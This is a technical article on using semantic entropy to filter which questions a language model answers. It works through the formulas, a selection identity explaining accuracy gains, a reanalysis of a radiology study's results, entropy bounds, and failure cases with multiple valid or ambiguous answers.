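# Filtering questions by semantic entropy: why accuracy rises, why coverage falls, and what the gain shows

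## What semantic entropy measures and how it is used as a filter

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. It is mainly used to decide which questions a system should answer. The system answers when the entropy is low and refuses, or hands the question to a person, when it is high. The share of right answers usually rises among the questions that remain, although the filter doesn't change any answers. This rise is easy to misread because the system is now answering a smaller, different set of questions.

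*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into the filter that later studies adopted.

### Why ask the same question several times

A language model writes an answer by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, while near zero the model almost always picks the most likely token. A single low-temperature answer therefore doesn't show how the probability was spread. A model that puts 95% on "Paris" and one that puts 40% on it, with several less likely alternatives, will both answer "Paris", but sampling ten answers from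 each at temperature 1 will show the difference.

Whether the spread of a model's answers is related to their accuracy has to be tested. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question, took the share of answers in the largest group of equivalent ones, and compared that share with how often the most common answer was correct. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, the two figures matched closely when the models answered directly. They no longer matched on mathematics problems when the models reasoned step by step. Models trained further by reinforcement learning or on human preferences were often overconfident. Most deployed assistants have had such training, so 80% agreement among their samples does not mean an 80% chance of being right. Filtering can still work as long as the model is wrong more often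 on questions where its answers are more spread out.

### From wordings to meanings

Entropy, the standard measure of spread for a probability distribution, is the negative sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm. It gives misleading results when applied directly to a model's answers, as Kuhn and colleagues show with the question "What is the capital of France?". If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now names Paris nine times in ten. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris wordings first gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

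The procedure samples M answers, sorts them into semantic clusters (groups of answers that mean the same thing), and computes the entropy over the clusters. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each follows logically from the other, given the question (two-way entailment). The comparison includes the question because an answer such as "Paris" asserts nothing on its own. A second model checks for entailment, either a small one built for the task or a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster if it finds no match. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand to test their checker, and it was right in 92.7% of cases on one question set and 95.5% on another.

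The remaining errors can raise or lower the entropy. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples said a television service launched in 1998 and others said "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the rule put the answers in separate clusters and the entropy rose, though hardly anyone asking would see a disagreement. OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, gives an example of the opposite error in a blog post also titled *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The checker treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames, where the difference matters.

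### The formulas, and one case by hand

For a question x, semantic entropy is

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) · log P(c | x),

where the sum runs over all meanings c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of every wording that carries the meaning c. Nobody can list every wording, so Farquhar and colleagues estimate P(c | x) from the sampled answers. They add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster, after a correction for length, and rescale the totals to sum to one.

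Commercial models often do not reveal these probabilities. For them Farquhar and colleagues introduced discrete semantic entropy (DSE), which simply counts answers:

DSE(x) = − Σ (nₖ / M) · log (nₖ / M),

where nₖ is the number of answers in cluster k. In their experiments it performed about as well as the full version.

Suppose a model answers a question 15 times, and 12 answers mean one thing and 3 another. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Their base-10 logarithms are −0.0969 and −0.6990, so the discrete semantic entropy (DSE) is 0.8 × 0.0969 + 0.2 × 0.6990 = 0.0775 + 0.1398 = 0.217. The system refuses a question when its DSE is above a set threshold, so it would answer this one at a threshold of 0.3 but refuse it at 0.2.

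| How 15 answers split | Base 10 | Natural logarithm | Base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14–1 | 0.106 | 0.245 | 0.353 |
| 12–3 | 0.217 | 0.500 | 0.722 |
| 9–6 | 0.292 | 0.673 | 0.971 |
| 12–1–1–1 | 0.313 | 0.720 | 1.039 |
| 15 different meanings | 1.176 | 2.708 | 3.907 |

Entropy depends on how the minority samples are distributed as well as on the size of the majority. At a base-10 threshold of 0.3, the system answers a question whose 15 samples split 9–6 but refuses one whose samples split 12–1–1–1, even though its majority is larger, because the three minority samples also differ in meaning from each other.

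The columns also show why a threshold from one paper cannot be copied directly into another system. The Paris figures above use natural logarithms. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, use base 10, with 15 samples and thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, roughly a half and a quarter of the maximum. In software that uses natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.3 would be far stricter, letting a question through only if at most one of the 15 samples differs in meaning from the rest. Multiplying a base-10 threshold by 2.303 converts it to natural logarithms. Some software also rescales the entropy. The method in CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)* divides it by the logarithm of the number of answers, which makes the choice of base irrelevant but changes the numbers again.

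The number of samples also matters, even with the base fixed. A meaning with a 5% probability under the model will be missing from all ten samples about 60% of the time, and a missing meaning adds nothing to the entropy. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using probability-based semantic entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. On average, DSE from ten samples was too low. With a threshold tuned on ten samples, the filter will therefore tend to refuse more questions if the operator later draws fifty.

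### The graded answer is usually not one of the samples

Most of these experiments use the samples only to decide whether the system answers. Farquhar et al. drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, then one more at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer, and graded only that one. McCabe et al. and Wienholt et al. did the same.

So the score describes the question, not the answer the user sees. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty, which is the spread of possible answers to an input, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. They found that confidence better predicts whether a given answer is correct. In the 12–3 case, the DSE is 0.217 whether the low-temperature answer agrees with the twelve, the three, or neither. It will usually agree with the twelve, but it may not, because the most probable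 meaning may be split among twenty wordings, each less probable than a rival answer that the model always words the same way.

OATML estimates that the procedure takes around ten times as much computation as a plain answer, counting both the extra samples and the comparisons between them.

### What Farquhar and colleagues tested

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and elementary mathematics word problems (SVAMP). The models had to reply in one sentence, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply matched the reference answer. Some of these datasets come with background passages, but the researchers withheld them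 because the models made too few errors to study when they had them, so the error rates in the experiment partly reflect this design choice.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached 0.790, while naive entropy, which is computed over wordings, reached 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true (0.698) and using a classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal state (0.687) worked about as well as naive entropy. The gap of about 0.1 between semantic and naive entropy is the best evidence that grouping answers by meaning is worth the effort. Even so, semantic entropy puts about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong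 order.

They also tested DSE on longer text, using 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, then measured how closely GPT-4's new answers agreed with it. DSE again had a higher AUROC than the alternatives, though the set was small.

These results were published in 2024 and come from 2023 models. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer open-weight models that take images as well as text. Semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.71, but the tasks differ too much to treat the drop from 0.790 as a trend. Short answers were part of the difficulty. On multiple-choice questions, the ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, which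 limited how well entropy could distinguish one question from another.

### Confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects what they call confabulations, answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

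Semantic entropy measures almost exactly the arbitrary part of this definition, so high entropy shows arbitrariness almost by construction. The experiments add evidence that high entropy is also linked to wrong answers. They test it against all wrong answers, including consistent ones, because the datasets do not label which errors are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also infer that confabulations made up a large part of these models' errors, which seems reasonable for the models and questions they used but might not hold for a different mix of errors.

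### Coverage and the three accuracies

The idea of letting a classifier refuse cases is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting cases and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) formally defined coverage and the risk on accepted cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two measures for language models.

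Four quantities describe what a filter does to a set of questions. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Suppose also that 80 of the questions pass the filter, and the model gets 56 of those right.

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, here 80%.
- Full accuracy is the share of right answers when the system answers everything, here 60%.
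- Retained accuracy is the share of right answers among the questions that pass, here 56 of 80, or 70%. With answers graded simply right or wrong, it equals one minus El-Yaniv and Wiener's risk.
- Refused accuracy is the share of right answers the model would have given on the questions the filter removed, here 4 of 20, or 20%.

Farquhar and colleagues use "rejection accuracy at X%" to mean the accuracy on the X% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, which are the questions retained, not those rejected. They fix the coverage, which determines the threshold, and also average over all cut-offs in an area measure called AURAC. Wienholt and colleagues fix the threshold instead, so two models under the same threshold can end up answering very different numbers of questions.

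Refused accuracy is the only one of the four measures that an operator cannot calculate from the answers a deployed system gives. In a test, the evaluators have a low-temperature answer and a reference answer for every question, so they can also grade the withheld answers. In use, the operator would have to keep the withheld answers and have someone check them.

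## Why accuracy on the answered questions rises

Accuracy on the refused questions is hard to observe in use, but together with coverage it determines how much a filter changes the measured accuracy. This relation is algebraic, so it holds whether the filter uses semantic entropy, some other score or a coin toss.

### The identity

Write c for coverage, A for full accuracy, K for retained accuracy (the questions kept) and R for refused accuracy. The system either answers or refuses each question, so full accuracy is the average of K and R, each weighted by its share of the questions:

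A = c·K + (1 − c)·R.

Subtracting both sides from K gives

K − A = (1 − c)·(K − R).

The gain in accuracy is the share of questions refused multiplied by the difference between accuracy on the retained questions and accuracy on the refused ones. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the filter refused 20%, and these accuracies were 70% and 20%. The gain is 0.2 × (70 − 20) = 10 points, from 60% to 70%.

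Survey researchers use the same formula to calculate how far missing respondents shift a survey's mean. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, apply it to a survey of quarterly spending on clothing in which the people who respond average $201. If 5% of the sample do not respond and average $501, the survey's mean is $15 too low. If 40% do not respond and average $228, it is $10.80 too low. A small difference among many missing people can therefore distort the mean almost as much as a large difference among a few. In a survey this shift is an error, because the researcher wants the mean for everyone. A filter is meant to produce this shift, but treating retained accuracy as the model's accuracy on the whole set of questions is the same mistake as treating the respondents' mean as the mean for everyone.

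A second form of the identity shows more directly what the filter has to get right. Give each question a 1 if the model's answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and separately a 1 if the system answers and a 0 if it refuses. The covariance of these two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only where the system answers and is right, so its average is c·K, and the covariance is c·K − c·A. Dividing by c gives

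K − A = Cov(right, answered) / c.

In the example, the covariance is 0.56 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.8 is again 10 points. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this form for samples of any origin and stresses that it is exact and needs no assumptions, since the right-hand side only rewrites the left. He then splits it into three factors, which for right and wrong answers are

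K − A = ρ · √((1 − c)/c) · √(A(1 − A)).

ρ is the correlation between being right and being answered, and is the only factor that reflects how well the filter selects questions. The second factor grows as coverage falls. The third is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as full accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. In the example, the three factors are 0.41, 0.5 and 0.49.

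### Selection and changed answers

Evolutionary biologists know a more general version as Price's equation. It splits the change in an average between two groups into two terms (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). One is a covariance that measures the effect of selection, where some members of the first group count for more than others in the second. The other measures the effect of changes in the members themselves, and is zero for a filter because filtering doesn't change any answers.

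The second term would matter if an operator also changed the answers, for instance by replacing each low-temperature answer with the most common meaning among the samples. Suppose this corrected 2 of the 24 wrong answers that passed the filter in the example and made no correct answer wrong. Retained accuracy would then be 58 of 80, or 72.5%. Of the 12.5-point rise, 10 points would come from selection and 2.5 from better answers. If a study makes both changes and reports only the final accuracy, readers cannot separate the two effects.

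The identity shows what must be true of the refused questions for accuracy to rise, and we can check whether it is true. It does not predict that a semantic-entropy filter will raise accuracy. Gardner defends Price's equation in the same way. Critics have compared the equation to advising a football team to win by scoring more goals than its opponents, which is correct but empty. Gardner replies that the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict it.

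### What the identity implies

When a system refuses some questions and answers others, its accuracy on the answered questions is higher than its accuracy would be on all questions exactly when the model would have done worse on the refused questions than on the answered ones. If the model would have done equally well on both groups, accuracy stays the same no matter how many questions the system refuses. If it would have done better on the refused questions, accuracy falls.

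Refusing questions at random does not change accuracy on average, because the refused questions resemble the retained ones. A single random draw will still shift it a little, and Meng gives the standard formula for the size of this shift. If a model answers 365 of 706 questions correctly, refusing 372 at random would typically shift its accuracy on the rest by about 2 points, up or down.

Filtering can only reduce the number of right answers the system gives or leave it unchanged. Groves and Couper make the corresponding point about surveys, where the respondents' total for a quantity that cannot be negative never exceeds the full sample's total. Jiang, Fu and colleagues write in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) that a model's "confidence can reorder correct answers but cannot create them." They use this fact to calculate that accuracy on the retained questions can be at most A/c, or 100%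 if A/c is larger, where A is the accuracy on all questions and c is the share retained.

The ceiling can rule out an accuracy target before anyone builds a filter. Jiang and colleagues asked eight small open-weight language models to diagnose patients with rare diseases. On the rarest diseases, the best model put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. Even a perfect filter that answered one case in ten could reach at most 46% accuracy. An operator who needs 50% at that coverage has to find a more accurate model or lower the target.

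### The radiology study

Wienholt and colleagues tested DSE as a filter on 706 questions about medical images from two public datasets. VQA-Med 2019 supplied 500 images from a teaching archive, each with one question. The questions are split equally among the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. RadDataset supplied 206 images from routine examinations, comprising 60 CT scans, 60 MR images, 60 radiographs and 26 angiograms. For these images, the model had to give the diagnosis, and four radiologists had agreed on the reference answer. Wienholt and colleagues describe their results as a best case because the most informative slice of each three-dimensional scan had already been selected.

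They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version). Each model answered every question 15 times to calculate the entropy and once more at low temperature for grading. An automatic check compared the low-temperature answer with the reference, a trained medical student reviewed the answers, and two senior radiologists settled the uncertain cases. An answer counted as right if its clinical meaning matched the reference, even if the wording differed.

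The model under test also clustered the 15 sampled answers by comparing each with every other in both directions, for a total of 210 comparisons per question. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost for GPT-4o at about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for the comparisons. They computed accuracy for all questions, for those with a DSE of at most 0.6, and for those with a DSE of at most 0.3.

Without filtering, GPT-4o answered 51.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 54.8%. Both did much better on VQA-Med (59.0% and 63.2%) than on RadDataset (34.0% and 34.5%). The overall accuracies don't measure how much of the gain from filtering depends on such differences between kinds of question.

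Two of the combined accuracies in the tables published by Wienholt and colleagues are wrong. The accuracy for GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.6 should be 65.9%, not 62.9%, and the accuracy for GPT-4.1 at 0.3 should be 68.3%, not 63.8%. Their preprint has the same errors. Multiplying the accuracy in each question category by its number of questions gives whole numbers of correct answers, which add up to 329 of 499 for GPT-4o and 341 of 499 for GPT-4.1. The printed gains of 14.2 and 13.5 points match the corrected accuracies.

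The same sums give every other quantity in the identity. The published tables don't include accuracy on the refused questions, but it can be calculated by subtracting the retained right answers from all the right answers and dividing by the number of refused questions.

| | GPT-4o, 0.6 | GPT-4o, 0.3 | GPT-4.1, 0.6 | GPT-4.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, of 706 | 499 | 334 | 626 | 499 |
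| Right answers given | 329 | 255 | 378 | 341 |
| Wrong answers given | 170 | 79 | 248 | 158 |
| Right answers withheld | 36 | 110 | 9 | 46 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 171 | 262 | 71 | 161 |
| Coverage | 70.7% | 47.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Retained accuracy | 65.9% | 76.3% | 60.4% | 68.3% |
| Refused accuracy | 17.4% | 29.6% | 11.3% | 22.2% |
| Retained minus refused, in points | 48.5 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 46.1 |
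| Gain over full accuracy, in points | 14.2 | 24.6 | 5.6 | 13.5 |

### Where the 24.6 points come from

The largest accuracy gain in the study is GPT-4o's, from 51.7% to 76.3% at the stricter threshold. Without the filter, GPT-4o gives 365 right answers and 341 wrong ones. With it, the system gives 255 right answers and 79 wrong ones. Accuracy rises because the number of wrong answers falls by 77%, while the number of right answers falls by only 30%.

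The filter refuses 372 of the 706 questions. GPT-4o would have answered 110 of these correctly, or 29.6%, compared with 76.3% of the 334 questions the filter keeps. The difference is 46.8 points, so refusing 52.7% of the questions raises accuracy by 0.527 × 46.8 = 24.6 points. This is about twelve times the typical shift of 2 points from refusing the same number of questions at random. Semantic entropy therefore does identify questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong, but imperfectly, since the filter also withholds 110 correct answers.

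For GPT-4.1 at the same threshold, the filter refuses 207 questions, 46 of which the model would have answered correctly. Accuracy is 68.3% on the retained questions and 22.2% on the refused ones. This difference of 46.1 points is almost the same as for GPT-4o, but the filter refuses a smaller share of the questions, 0.293, so the gain is also smaller, at 0.293 × 46.1 = 13.5 points. Fewer of GPT-4.1's questions exceed a DSE of 0.3 because its samples disagree less often. At the looser threshold of 0.6, the filter also refuses 207 questions for GPT-4o, and the gain is 14.2 points.

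Across the table's four columns, the difference between retained and refused accuracy stays between 46 and 49 points, while the gain ranges from 5.6 to 24.6. The gain varies almost entirely because the number of refusals does. A reader who saw only the gains might wrongly conclude that the filter works more than four times as well in one setting as in another.

Conversely, a large gain can come with a weak separation. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, which ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms. On the rarest diseases, its first candidate was right in 13.3% of cases. When they kept only the 10% of cases in which the first candidate had the widest lead over the second, accuracy rose to 29.0%. By the identity, accuracy on the other 90% must have been about 11.6%. The two groups differ by only 17 points, compared with 46 for GPT-4.1, but the gain of 15.7 points is larger than GPT-4.1's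 13.5 because the filter excludes 90% of the cases.

### Tightening the threshold

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) write in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that rejecting more examples reduces the error rate on those that remain. This usually happens, but it depends on which examples are rejected. The identity applies each time the threshold tightens, starting from the questions that passed the previous threshold, so accuracy rises if the model would have done worse on the newly refused questions than on those that still pass.

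For GPT-4o, a threshold of 0.6 removes 207 questions, with 171 wrong answers and 36 right ones, or nearly five wrong answers for each right one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes another 165 questions, with 91 wrong answers and 74 right ones. This second batch has about twice as many right answers as the first and about half as many wrong ones. Accuracy on the remaining questions still rises from 65.9% to 76.3%, because the model would have been right on only 44.8% of the second batch.

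Removing a batch of questions raises retained accuracy whenever the model is less accurate on that batch than on the questions retained so far. As the filter tightens, retained accuracy rises, so batches with higher accuracy can meet this condition. At a threshold of 0.3, retained accuracy is 76.3%, and removing a further batch that GPT-4o would have answered correctly 70% of the time would still raise it. An operator who looks only at retained accuracy therefore has a reason to keep refusing questions that the model usually gets right.

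Accuracy can also fall. GPT-4o answered 21 of the 60 CT questions correctly (35%), but only 1 of the 5 that passed the threshold of 0.3 (20%). The gain in the identity is negative here because GPT-4o was right more often on the rejected questions (20 of 55) than on those that passed. Five questions are too few to show that entropy is misleading on CT scans.

### How close the filter comes to a perfect one

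A gain is easier to judge when compared with the largest possible gain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the same upper bound as Jiang and colleagues and call the shortfall from it the selective-classification gap.

GPT-4o has 365 right answers, and a threshold of 0.3 keeps 334 questions. A perfect filter with the same coverage would therefore have reached 100% accuracy, 23.7 points more than the entropy filter did. GPT-4.1 has 387 right answers, and a threshold of 0.6 keeps 626 questions, so its ceiling is 61.8%, 1.4 points above its retained accuracy of 60.4%. The GPT-4.1 setting has the smallest gain in the study but is closest to its ceiling, while the GPT-4o setting has the largest gain but is furthest from its ceiling. This is partly because the GPT-4.1 filter refuses only 80 questions, and refusing 80 at random would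 have left accuracy only about 7 points below the ceiling. The entropy filter recovered roughly four-fifths of those 7 points, compared with about half of a 48-point difference for GPT-4o at 0.3.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to several causes, including questions whose answers are inherently unpredictable and scores that rank questions in the wrong order. They also find that recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed error rates, does little to close the gap because the usual methods barely change the ranking. Rescaling semantic entropy has the same limitation. Changing the base of the logarithm, dividing the entropy by its maximum or mapping it to an estimated chance of error may make the threshold easier to interpret. But as long as questions with higher entropy still get higher scores, the filter will refuse the same questions at any given coverage, so accuracy on the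 answered questions will not change.

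## Why disagreement between samples goes with error

The filter raised accuracy in the radiology study because both models were wrong much more often on questions where their samples disagreed. Part of this link is a matter of logic, since samples that contradict each other cannot all be right if a question has only one right answer. The rest depends on how language models behave and can be established only by testing.

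### What disagreement guarantees

If a question has exactly one right meaning and the clustering puts every sample with that meaning in the same cluster, the share of right samples cannot exceed the share of the largest cluster. For example, if the largest cluster holds 9 of 15 samples, at least 6 samples are wrong, no matter which cluster, if any, is right.

Fano's inequality connects this share to entropy. The information theorist Robert Fano proposed it in 1952 and formally published it in 1961, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012). It gives a minimum for how often a guess about an unknown quantity must fail, based on how uncertain the quantity is. Here the unknown is the cluster of a sample picked at random from the 15, and the best guess is the largest cluster. If e is the share of samples outside the largest cluster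 and K is the number of clusters, then

DSE ≤ h(e) + e · log(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e · log e − (1 − e) · log(1 − e) is the entropy of a two-way split.

A sample's cluster can be identified in two steps, as in the proof in *Quantum information theory*. The first is to find out whether the sample is in the largest cluster, which removes an uncertainty of h(e). For the share e of samples outside it, the second is to find which of the other K − 1 clusters the sample is in. The entropy over those clusters is at most log(K − 1), so this step adds at most e log(K − 1) to the total. Both terms are zero when all the samples are in one cluster. A high entropy therefore requires many samples outside the largest cluster.

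For a given size of the largest cluster, the entropy is highest when all the other samples differ in meaning. If the largest cluster holds 9 of 15 samples and the other six all differ, e is 0.4 and the DSE in base 10 is 0.292 + 0.4 × log 6 = 0.604. If it holds 10, the DSE is at most 0.509. A DSE above 0.6 therefore means that the largest cluster holds at most 9 samples and that at least 6 of the 15 samples are wrong. By the same reasoning, a DSE above 0.3 means that the largest cluster holds at most 12 samples and that at least 3 of the 15 are wrong.

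| Samples in the largest cluster, of 15 | Wrong samples, at least | Lowest possible DSE | Highest possible DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 0.171 | 0.211 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.217 | 0.313 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.252 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.276 | 0.509 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.292 | 0.604 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.300 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.387 | 0.782 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.458 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.477 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.599 | 1.016 |

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for the model's full distribution over meanings. When entropy exceeds a given level, no meaning, including the right one, can have more than a certain probability. The paper's result for low entropy is weaker, because low entropy guarantees that one meaning dominates, but the chance that this meaning is right depends on how well the model does on average.

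### From the samples to the graded answer

The bound applies to the samples, but the evaluators grade a separate low-temperature answer. If nine samples are right and the other six are each wrong in a different way, the filter refuses the question at a threshold of 0.6, although the low-temperature answer is probably right. In an example from Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o also answered a VQA-Med question correctly, but the DSE was 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would have removed the answer. At a DSE of 0.5, the largest cluster holds at most 10 of the 15 samples.

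In principle, a model could have high entropy on every question and still have the right answer in its largest cluster each time. GPT-4o could therefore have been right on all the questions that the 0.6 threshold refused, but its measured accuracy on them was only 17.4%. A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned an answer usually puts most of its probability on it, while a model that has not learned it spreads the probability over several plausible answers.

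Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured the link on other kinds of task. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 130 prompts: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 tasks with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They drew five samples per prompt from each model and graded the most common answer. That answer was wrong in 9.5% of the 421 pairings of prompt and model where all five samples agreed, and in 61.6% of the 99 where they did not.

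The amount of disagreement also mattered. The figures for different thresholds imply that the majority answer was right on a little under half of the prompts that split 4–1, but on only about a fifth of those with a more even split. The counts are small, but the direction fits the explanation. Even with disagreement, 38 of the 99 majority answers were right.

Entropy separated right from wrong answers much better on the constraint tasks (AUROC 0.963) than on mathematics (0.680) or multiple choice (0.656). The 0.963 does not apply to ordinary questions, because for the constraint tasks Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each sample met the constraint and computed the entropy over those results. An operator who can run such a check can reject bad answers directly, without entropy.

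### Entropy and the share of the leading answer

The bound depends on the largest cluster, so an operator could filter on the size of that cluster instead. The two rules often give different results. For example, an entropy threshold of 0.3 accepts a 9–6 split but rejects a 12–1–1–1 split, even though the second has the larger top cluster. At this threshold, a question with 9, 10 or 11 samples in its largest cluster passes only if all the remaining samples agree.

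The reversals are larger at a threshold of 0.6. A question whose 15 samples split 4–4–4–3 by meaning has a DSE of 0.599 and passes, while a question with nine samples that agree and six that all differ has a DSE of 0.604 and fails. If only one meaning is right, at most 4 samples can be right on the first question, compared with up to 9 on the second.

For a system that shows the user one answer, the share of samples in the largest cluster seems a better default than entropy, because whether that answer is right does not depend on how the other samples divide. If the probabilities are accurate, the smallest possible chance of error is one minus the largest probability, as *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) notes, and entropy only bounds it. The shares from a deployed assistant are often overconfident, so an operator still has to check them against graded answers.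 A rule such as "answer if at least 12 of 15 samples agree" is easy to explain and does not depend on the base of a logarithm. The share of the cluster that contains the low-temperature answer would be better still, because it also catches cases where that answer belongs to a minority.

Arana and colleagues prefer entropy to the margin between the top answers because, they argue, the minority samples carry information. A model that gives four different diagnoses may be more likely to be wrong than one that gives only two. Their experiment cannot show whether entropy also beats the share of samples in the largest cluster, because with only five samples the two scores never rank a pair of splits in opposite orders. Entropy only separates splits with the same largest cluster, such as 3–2 and 3–1–1. An operator with graded questions and more samples can test both scores.

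### Questions with several right answers

The bound fails when a question has several correct answers, because correct samples can then fall in different clusters. One question in Tomov and colleagues' data asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that names each of them in 5 of 15 samples makes no mistakes, but its DSE is 0.477, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 removes the question.

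Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the model's distribution over answers can solve this problem, because any such distribution matches one possible truth exactly and misses another badly. They also tested existing uncertainty measures on questions with several right answers, estimating how likely each answer should be from how often the relevant facts occur together. The measures performed close to random. However, they were tested on whether uncertainty tracks the distance between the model's distribution and the estimated one. A filter needs less than that, since a model that always answers "oxygen" is far from the estimated distribution but never wrong.

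Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well 16 uncertainty measures detect wrong answers from five models. They compiled 539 questions, each in three versions. The first version has one right answer. The second asks for any one of several right answers. The third leaves out a detail that the model needs, so the right response is to ask for clarification. Human annotators checked every question and edited those that needed it. The table gives the AUROC of probability-based semantic entropy.

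| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

When questions had several right answers, the measure became much weaker for the two most accurate models but hardly changed for two of the smaller ones. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a larger model has learned several and varies between them. If so, this kind of needless refusal becomes more common as models learn more.

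They also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which do not reveal token probabilities. For these they used simpler measures, including the number of semantic clusters, and reported the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for refusing at random and 1 for refusing all the wrong answers first. When questions had several right answers, the ratio for the number of clusters fell from 0.441 to 0.182 on GPT-5.4 and from 0.340 to −0.029 on GPT-5.6, slightly worse than refusing at random.

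### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity can raise or lower entropy. Goloburda and colleagues used underspecified questions, which might not say which region or building they are about. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. They usually picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. A filter therefore lets many such questions through, although the system should have asked what the user meant.

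Other ambiguous questions do produce disagreement. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of asking how many levels Pac-Man has. The reference answers include both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A small model that they trained to predict errors from semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error on this question.

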